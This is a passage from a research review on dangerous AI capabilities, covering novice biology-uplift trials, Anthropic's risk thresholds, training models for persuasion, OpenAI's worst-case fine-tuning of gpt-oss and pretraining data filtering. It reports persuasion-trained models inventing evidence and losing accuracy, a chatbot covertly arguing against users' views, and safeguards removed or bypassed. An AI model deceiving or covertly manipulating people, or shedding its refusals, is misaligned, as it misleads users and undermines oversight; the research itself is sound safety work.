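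People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. But the participants may not have got the most out of the models. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet 40% of them never uploaded an image, which might have helped with problems that were easier to photograph than to describe. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, warns that the trial may understate what people could do in practice once they had learned to use the models well.

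Heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones, so using the models more probably would not have improved results. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Novices at a computer

Models of the same generation helped novices much more with answering questions than with handling samples. Zhang and colleagues tested two groups of novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience usually did one coding task each, either with models or with only the internet.

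The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, which makes the effect sound larger than it was. The models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still more than a threefold improvement. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts without models scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the fourth, about molecular biology, the experts scored higher, at 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

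The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave novices ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. The written results also come from only ten people, some of whom may have had practice at evaluating language models.

Novices did no better with the models on one long virology design task, scoring 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for this task, which suggests that much of the models' value on other tasks came from finding the right information. But this result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

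Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring is riskier in a laboratory, where a wrong answer can waste days of work before anyone notices. Even with models, the novices got more than four out of five problems wrong on average. The problems were deliberately hard, but a laboratory project may also contain a few hard questions, and one mistake can be enough to ruin it.

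### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Some novices in the physical trial failed for this reason. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, who read participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Before starting bench work, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and choose a suitable way to join them. This part took place entirely on a computer and needed no manual skill.

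In the original trial, people passed this stage if the materials they requested included the right ones. But many requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones, so Rodriguez and colleagues judged each person by what they used in their last attempt.

| Participants with models | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
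| Also used a suitable method | Not counted separately | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success after a correct plan | 21% | 41% |

In the original count, 44 people seemed to have had the right plan but failed to carry it out, which suggested that they lacked hands-on skill. In the new count, only 17 people fit that description. Another 31 had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were.

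The conversations show that the models often gave incorrect advice, which novices were poorly equipped to recognize as wrong. The trial's researchers had also seen models suggest wrong sequences and materials. Outside the trial, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in 2025 that models could look up DNA sequences but struggled to design a complete construct, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

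The 41% is an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, because some people with the wrong plan might have failed at the bench anyway. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in general. As a rough estimate, if good advice had led all 60 people to start with a correct plan and 41% of them had succeeded, that would have been about 25 people, or 32% of the group with models, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. The models would then have looked quite useful for this task, although most people would still have failed.

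The cell culture results are further evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't explain all of the novices' difficulties. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it relies on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, which people usually learn from a mentor. Yet 55% of the novices who had only the internet succeeded. They did far worse at DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty was in planning. Virus production better supports the tacit knowledge explanation, since few people in either group managed it. But participants could start it only after succeeding at cell culture, so some had little time left.

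According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better. The second improvement may matter as much as the first, because novices often don't know what to ask. But neither improvement shows that more novices would finish the work. The researchers chose the planning stage partly because they expected models to be good at it, so it is a favourable test for the newer models. A novice with a correct plan would still have to carry it out, and 17 of the 29 people who had one did not.

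Tacit knowledge was therefore an obstacle in 2025, but a smaller one than the headline result suggested. The planning mistakes were about written information, so they had little to do with slow laboratory feedback. General improvements in models can remove such mistakes without anyone running an experiment, and apparently did so within about a year.

### Other trials in physical laboratories

Other evidence from physical laboratories is thin. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Employees who had never done this kind of work tried to get bacteria to produce a small protein, using either a reasoning model and the internet or the internet alone. The researchers wrote that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person. They also found such studies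 slow to plan and hard to do well. A small pilot cannot measure a moderate effect any better than the larger trial could.

AISI has reported more positive results. In its tests, non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as a group with the internet alone. A language model graded the protocols on a ten-point scale, and scientists checked a selection of them in a laboratory to see whether the grades were realistic. Because the tests measured writing rather than laboratory work, the result is closer to that of the computer-based study than to that of the trial, and the effect is similar in size to the computer-based study's.

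AISI also has unpublished evidence about physical work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports its finding that novices can do difficult lab work with a language model's help. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, went further and described this work as previously out of reach for non-experts. Showing uplift requires a comparison with a similar group that had no model, because more than half of the internet-only group in the larger trial succeeded at cell culture. AISI said it hoped to publish more of these results.

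All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier. According to METR, the larger trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. AI companies released four new frontier models during the eight weeks it ran. The trial's co-author recommends running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are still a good guide. Active Site intends to repeat its own trial. A repeat with 2026 models would show whether better planning advice leads to more completed work. The forecasters thought a result of 25% with models and 5% without would justify raising their estimate of outbreak risk to 0.7%.

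### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI companies can't wait for trials like these before deciding how to release a model. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. The lower, CB-1, concerns help with existing weapons, and the higher, CB-2, concerns help with new ones. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. In November it judged that its stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2.

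Anthropic says its models may give significant uplift without meeting the current definition of its higher threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold once covered models that could "significantly help" people trying to make new weapons. Anthropic then reworded it to cover models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

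The judgement has also become harder. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* calls the company's decision on the higher threshold "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5, the version without the extra safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later decision, notes that Anthropic depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for this threshold that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

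Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about what new models can do. The tasks that still do are mostly difficult ones, which the researchers think are more relevant to real risks. Recent models have improved most on these difficult tasks.

Safeguards can also keep the public from using some of a model's abilities. Anthropic releases its strongest models for general use with safeguards that block some biology tasks, whereas the novices in the laboratory trial used models without such filters. Safeguards seemed weak in the computer-based study, where 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. That study used models from 2025, so the figure may not apply to newer safeguards.

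Trials with novices are most relevant to the lower threshold. The higher threshold concerns well-resourced teams, whose members may have spent years acquiring the tacit knowledge that novices lack. METR considers trials with such experts essential but much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

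## Can a model be trained to persuade when the signal is a change of opinion?

Training on changes of opinion can make a language model more persuasive, though the measured gains are modest. In the largest experiment, a reward model trained on people's reactions made open-weight models about a third more persuasive. Those models could already change people's minds, so training did not have to start from zero reward. There is much less evidence that such training produces lasting changes of opinion or affects what people do.

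### An expensive and noisy score

A model that practises persuasion on people needs a new listener for almost every attempt, because someone who has already heard an argument can't hear it as new again. If the model is scored by how much the listener's opinion changes, the score also depends heavily on who is listening. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after each message from a model trying to persuade them. They sorted 84 people into two groups by how their opinions had moved. The average change was about 4 points on a 100-point scale in one group and about 44 in the other, where most of the movement came early and some of it reversed later.

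Two equal groups with those averages have a combined standard deviation of about 20 points, even if everyone within a group reacts identically. By a rough calculation, a researcher would then need about 6,300 listeners per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two models. Kobi Hackenburg, who leads research on AI persuasion at AISI, explains in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* that comparing systems takes unusually large samples because the effects are small.

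Skilled people also struggle to learn from this signal. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 43 elite debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. For each of a debater's roughly 20 earlier conversations, the tool showed how far the listener's opinion had moved and what an AI model would have said instead. The debaters' persuasiveness then rose by 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), which may be due to chance.

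Persuasion is in some ways easier to score than laboratory work, because people can answer a survey quickly and on a fine scale, and thousands of them can talk to copies of a model at once.

### What the reward model added

The main evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to persuade them of a position the researchers had chosen in advance. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect was the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

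The researchers tried two kinds of training. First, they trained open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment. Second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change. During a new conversation, the reward model picked the most promising of several replies drafted by the language model.

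Imitation raised the persuasive effect by 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant (P=0.23). The reward model raised it by 2.32 points, from a starting level of 7.3. According to the study's 2025 preprint, an 8-billion-parameter model rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take about 8,400 hours, or nearly a year of continuous talk. Many people took part at once, so all three experiments together took only a little over five months. The reward model learned from fewer than one-hundredth as many scored attempts as Bailey and colleagues' theorem prover, though it also produced a much smaller improvement. Learning from noisy human scores therefore did not require practice on the scale of the mathematics projects.

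Noise may explain why imitation failed. Some dialogues rank among the most persuasive only because the listener was easy to persuade, and a model learns nothing useful from copying them. The reward model was also trained on unsuccessful conversations, so it could learn what distinguished the successful ones.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result from a smaller experiment, in which 835 people read texts on ten divisive issues. Supervised training on persuasive writing increased the opinion change from a model's texts by 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage that trained the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added only 0.03. With about 167 people in each group, the 0.03 estimate could be off by roughly 0.2 in either direction, so it doesn't rule out a gain like the reward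 model's. The experiment may have missed other real effects too, since it found no effect from GPT-4's texts compared with neutral ones, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points.

The reward model helped frontier models less, adding an average of 0.63 points to a starting level of 9.8. It produced no gain in one experiment and a gain of 0.80 points in the next. The researchers suggest that these models' draft replies were more alike, which left the reward model less to choose from. They regard their results as a lower bound on what a reward model could add, because their method limited how much the drafts could differ.

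### Larger models, personal details and facts

The table compares the reward model with the other influences that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. All figures are points on the 100-point scale.

| Influence | Starting effect | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open-weight models | 7.3 | +2.32 |
| Reward model, frontier models | 9.8 | +0.63 |
| Imitation of persuasive dialogues | 7.3 | +0.26 (not significant) |
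| Ten times as much pretraining computation | 10.6 | +1.59 (projected) |
| Personal information about the listener | 8.5 | +0.43 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | +2.3 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 8.6 | +3.5 |

Many people had expected personalisation to matter most, but no method of tailoring arguments to the listener added more than one point.

The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o bears most directly on the brake argument. OpenAI released them seven months apart, and the researchers believe they were the same size and differed only in their later training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. That is a larger gain than the reward model gave any group of models, and slightly more than the 3.19 points projected from 100 times as much pretraining computation. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, but if it was trying to make a better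 general assistant, the added persuasiveness was a by-product, as exploit development seems to have been for Anthropic. This counts against the premise that a model can't get the skill by another route.

The researchers attribute much of the variation in persuasiveness to how many checkable claims a model makes. When they compared rhetorical strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation across all conditions in the study, and 75% among models that companies had trained for general use.

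The number of claims explains less of the reward model's effect. The reward model led open-weight models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. That rate comes from the other comparison and may not apply here, but the reward model had probably learned to recognise something else about good replies, such as which claims suited the conversation.

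In the study with debaters, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that ordinary commercial models instructed to persuade beat the debaters by 4.6 points. The models replied immediately with almost 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The models' lead therefore seems to come mainly from how much relevant information they can produce quickly, an ability they owe largely to pretraining.

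### Accuracy fell as persuasion rose

Training a model to change opinions gives it no reason to be truthful. Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search rate 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share usually fell when persuasion rose:

- The reward model lowered it by 2.2 percentage points in open-weight models.
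- It was 12.5 points lower in the newer version of GPT-4o than in the older one.
- An instruction to use facts and evidence lowered it from 78% to 62% in the newer GPT-4o.

Imitation training did the reverse, raising accuracy by 4.9 points with no reliable gain in persuasion. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalisation would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition, and that 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%.

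This doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. One model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up, though this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, inaccurate claims also had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making more and more claims may run out of reliable facts and use weaker material.

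Listeners often fail to notice when a model persuades them of something false. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models persuaded people to accept false answers to questions about scientific reasoning. When people could check the answers against outside feedback, a model's persuasiveness depended on its track record with them, though they adjusted their trust far from perfectly. People rarely get such feedback in a political conversation.

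The loss of accuracy does little to support the idea of a natural brake, because a developer who only wants to change opinions could ignore it. A developer who wants a truthful model would have to give up some persuasiveness or find a better reward.

### RL on simulated listeners

Picking the best of several drafts is a limited form of training. The language model stays the same, and the reward model can choose only from replies that the language model already writes. RL over whole conversations would change the language model and could teach it to plan ahead, for example by raising a minor point early because it will help later. This would normally take many more scored conversations, so researchers have mostly replaced people with language models that play the listener.

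*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of historical criminal trials in London. One model argued for conviction over three turns, and another played a juror who reported how likely it was to convict. The reward was the change in that probability. With a stubborn juror that started at 10%, the average change rose over only 100 training steps from 49 to 86 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37 to 86 for an 8-billion-parameter model. The largest possible change was 90 points, so both models had almost solved the task.

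The models had also learned to invent evidence. Training raised the number of claims with no basis in the evidence provided from about one per trial to more than six. The increase carried over to two tasks they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. They also got worse at recognising their own inventions, so they seem to have been partly confused as well as deceptive. When the researchers added a penalty for dishonest and coercive tactics, the models used less than half as many, but the change in the juror's belief improved by only about a quarter.

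Other projects support the same conclusion. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, RL made a 3-billion-parameter model much more persuasive to listeners that were also models, though it was still less persuasive than frontier models. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimated a simulated listener's state of mind at every turn, which gives the persuader feedback throughout the conversation instead of only at the end. Simulation can therefore make the reward frequent and easy to obtain.

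It is doubtful that simulated listeners can make the reward accurate. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between the arguments that language models judged would change their minds and those that had changed people's minds. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to novelty and emotion. Moore and colleagues found that appeals to authority were associated with smaller changes of opinion in people. A model that practised on simulated listeners might therefore learn to rely on appeals that put real people off.

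Moore and colleagues also tested ordinary simulated listeners. A judge rated how human their reactions looked, and they scored about 65 out of 100, compared with 80 for real people. The choice of simulated listener also changed which frontier model appeared most persuasive. A simulator with an explicit record of related beliefs scored 81, so better substitutes for real listeners may be possible. However, the judge was also a language model, and a simulator can look human without reacting to new arguments as people would.

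The 86-point gain is thus a poor guide to how persuasive the trained model would be to a person, since part of it may reflect a juror that was easy to persuade. The results with people are more trustworthy, but they come from a method that applied much less training pressure. Testing a model on human listeners before and after RL, with a harmless topic and independent fact-checking, could settle the question.

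### What lasts, and what people do

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained, so a change of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4. This follow-up was part of the first experiment, which took place before they trained the reward model, so it doesn't show whether the extra 2.32 points lasted. The reward model learned only from opinions expressed during the study, so it would be a less reliable guide to lasting persuasion if the effects of some kinds of argument faded faster than others.

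A further problem is that success at changing opinions may not predict success at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, but the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

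Facts and evidence were among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures (16.2 points, against 23.7 for a combination of all of them). Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did, so getting a supporter to act seems to be a different task from convincing an opponent.

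Both studies had too few conditions for the missing correlation to be strong evidence. The 95% interval for the correlation is about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first study and about −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. A moderate link between the two effects could have gone unnoticed, especially because the strategies produced similar numbers of signatures. The difference in how facts and evidence performed is more convincing because it appeared in both studies.

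Training a model on survey answers might reward the wrong approach for someone who wants signatures or donations. But a signature is clearer than an opinion, and a computer can record it immediately. Easy online actions therefore have a well-defined reward, even if voting or changing a habit doesn't.

Untrained models are already good at prompting some of these actions. In their last experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared models with professional canvassers from a British fundraising company. The models were more than three times as effective at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

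### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Participants in all these studies had agreed to a conversation on a subject the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that agreement. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

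The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0.000 to 0.069), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have changed the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The subject came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But the arguments were also passing remarks, which are much weaker than a long conversation full of facts, and they had little effect even on the people who received them. Among people who received at least one because of the experiment, the estimated change was 0.068 standard deviations, and people with more openings for the subject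 did not change more.

Participants also rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that pushed users harder might persuade more of them but would also be easier to catch.

Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, so they did not test what persuasion training would add. Training might make each remark more effective, but it would not make people raise the subject more often. The result suggests that learning from covert persuasion would be much harder than learning from a survey. The number of people needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so an effect about a tenth as large takes more than 100 times as many people to measure. On this evidence, noisy feedback is a serious obstacle to learning subtle influence in everyday use, but a much smaller one to learning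 to win over someone who has agreed to a debate.

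## What happened when developers trained for risky skills directly, or removed the knowledge first?

When OpenAI trained an open-weight model directly for risky skills in 2025, most of the improvement came from ending its refusals and letting it search the web. In separate studies, filtering the relevant text out before pretraining had a much larger effect, at least on tests of knowledge. These are the closest published research has come to controlled tests of the brake argument, since OpenAI added reward without changing the base model, and the filtering studies changed what a model had read while keeping the rest of its training nearly the same.

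### OpenAI's worst-case versions of gpt-oss

Because users can retrain an open-weight model, its refusals are weak evidence that it is safe. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They used OpenAI's RL methods to train one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical experts and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

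They compared the results with OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the largest gain was on long questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero on these because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored higher than experts, who got about 20%. The model already had most of the knowledge behind this gain. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to web browsing and the end of refusals. The trained version beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge but did worse than o3 on the other three internal tests. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra practice.

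In cybersecurity, the researchers used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to get past a program's protections to find hidden text. On professional-level challenges, the trained version did slightly better than the original, but within the margin of error. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the trained version scored 3 percentage points below o3. On simulated networks that required a complete attack, every model failed every time without hints. The researchers also tried several other ways to improve the scores, but none added more than four points.

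Removing refusals and adding browsing, the two main sources of improvement in biology, helped little in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on these general skills, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a little more practice on security tasks made no clear difference.

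The trained versions also added little to what people could already get from other open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before its special training. On SecureBio's outside tests, the biology version averaged 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. OpenAI found that Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, two Chinese models released during the assessment, were competitive with the biology version. The researchers had not given these other models special training, so the comparison understates what someone could do with them.

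This comparison helped OpenAI decide to release the model, but Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in it. If every developer asks only whether a new model is much more dangerous than existing ones, small increases could add up to a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large change.

### Sparse reward, a weak base model or too little effort?

Sparse reward probably doesn't explain the small gains in biology. The model practised mostly on written questions, which a computer or another model can mark quickly, so it could earn rewards from the start. Because the marking was quick, the experiment also doesn't test whether slow laboratory results hold models back.

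Sparse reward is more plausible in cybersecurity, at least for the hardest tasks. No model completed a simulated network attack unaided, so RL on those tasks alone would have had nothing to reinforce. But gpt-oss did well on the easiest challenges, and it solved many of the professional ones in a small share of attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take about 367 attempts at each. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts in private but would probably not risk it on a live system.

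OpenAI's scoring may also have hidden some improvement on challenges the model could already sometimes solve. OpenAI reported pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. If training raised the success rate on a challenge from 20% to 50%, pass@12 would rise only from 93% to nearly 100%.

A weak base model explains the cybersecurity results better than sparse reward does. The failures that Wallace and colleagues describe would have hurt the model on any long computer task. Later models got much better at exploits as they improved at programming and working autonomously, as one would expect if general ability had been the obstacle. In biology, the base model may have lacked knowledge, because OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of its pretraining data. The researchers acknowledge that many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge of the world than on reasoning,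 so more pretraining might have helped more than RL did.

Limited effort probably played some part too. The researchers used OpenAI's best methods, but they describe their training data as fairly small and incomplete, with no previously unknown weaknesses in real software, for example. METR (2025), which reviewed the methods, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent recommendations and part of the sixth, which was to set clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not disclose them, so outsiders can't check how close the trained version came to them.

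The base model is now more than a year old. The assessment was a reasonable guide to gpt-oss in August 2025 but is a poor guide to what the same effort would achieve with a current open model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The gain from ending refusals may also be larger now. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested open models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on biochemical and security tasks, and found that safeguards had been holding back more dangerous capability in larger models.

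### Models that never read the text

Halving the biology text in a model's pretraining data seems to make little difference. OpenAI cut several biology collections in gpt-oss's pretraining data roughly in half. Yet when neither model refused, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut this way. The two models differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cut. But the result makes sense, because a model that reads a fact 50 times instead of 100 will probably still learn it, whereas one that never reads it may give the right answer almost no probability.

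O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested something much closer to complete removal in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, both on ordinary text and on text filtered to remove dual-use biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

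The researchers measured what the models knew about dual-use biology with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions cover harmless facts that serve as a proxy for dangerous ones. Someone who always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46%, and the unfiltered model scored only about 50%, so its raw score would have been very weak evidence of what it knew.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which a model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

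The filtered models' low scores also lasted through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related biology text. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid one such safeguard but did not raise the filtered models' scores. This supports the view that most later safeguards hide knowledge the model still has, while filtering prevents the model from learning it.

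The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training text, expecting this to protect the models further. It gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and in many cases the filtered models' scores went up. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough about the subject from the false documents to guess better.

### Larger models have more to lose

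The effect of filtering seems to grow with model size. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Such a model learns to fill in missing parts of a protein, much as a language model learns to predict words, and can then help estimate how a mutation will affect the protein. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

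Filtering made the models worse with viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins nearly unchanged. The gap on viral proteins widened with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins (95% interval 13% to 60%), compared with 99% for other proteins. The larger filtered models evidently could not infer most of the missing information from the proteins they did see.

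The results behind this average vary a lot. In the largest model, about three quarters of the loss in predicting viral sequences came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between model sizes.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found the same trend in language models, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual words and passages from the training data. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. It scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about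 a thirtyfold cut in computing power.

### Is the lost knowledge expensive to restore?

Maiwald and colleagues found that further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80, even for the largest model. By a rough calculation, retraining that model took less than half a percent of the computing used to pretrain it.

Recovery did take more computing as model size increased, and the researchers think this could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Their figures support this only weakly. Recovery took three to six times as much computing for the model with 3 billion parameters as for the one with 650 million, but the larger model also uses 4.1 times as much computing per token. The increase between these two sizes may therefore mean only that larger models use more computing per token, not that they need more of the missing data. The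 amount of data needed did rise between 150 million and 650 million parameters.

Rathi and Radford did not find that larger models needed to see a growing share of their pretraining data again. The two projects measured this share differently. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. In Rathi and Radford's work, the same amount of extra text would therefore be a smaller share for a larger model.

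The durability of filtering also depends on what researchers measure. In *DETER* (2026), filtered models caught up with unfiltered ones at predicting medical text after about 100,000 further tokens, compared with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The *DETER* models were small, which may explain part of the difference. It is probably also easier to learn the vocabulary and style of medical writing, which immediately improves predictions, than to learn enough facts to pass a test.

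O'Brien and colleagues concede that even 300 million tokens is not much, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. Getting the right text may be harder. The WMDP project, which supplied the test and the biology text for *Deep Ignorance*, cost more than $200,000 and covered only harmless material. Someone who wanted dangerous text would need experts to find or write it. For language models, then, filtering does more to make an attacker depend on expertise than to raise the cost of computing. Getting the right data is hardly an obstacle for protein models, because protein sequences are mostly public.

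### How far does prior knowledge decide the outcome?

The experiments suggest that, for factual knowledge, what a model has read matters more than a modest amount of extra reward. They leave open whether a filtered model could learn a dangerous skill by RL, because none of the filtering studies tried to restore the missing knowledge through RL alone. The studies that restored it did so by showing the model the missing material. Researchers could test this safely with medicine, by giving filtered and unfiltered models the same RL on medical problems and comparing their success rates.

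The closest existing evidence comes from the protein models. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest models further on measured effects of mutations in non-viral proteins. This raised the filtered model's score on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, where 1 is a perfect ranking of the mutations. But the unfiltered model also improved and stayed 0.091 ahead. Training on related tasks made up for some of the missing knowledge but left most of the gap.

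Filtering also suits some of the three domains much better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. If so, filtering works best in biology. Exploit development draws heavily on ordinary programming, which no developer would want to remove, and persuasive writing appears throughout the training data. Removing the specialist material in those two domains could still leave the model with most of the underlying skill.

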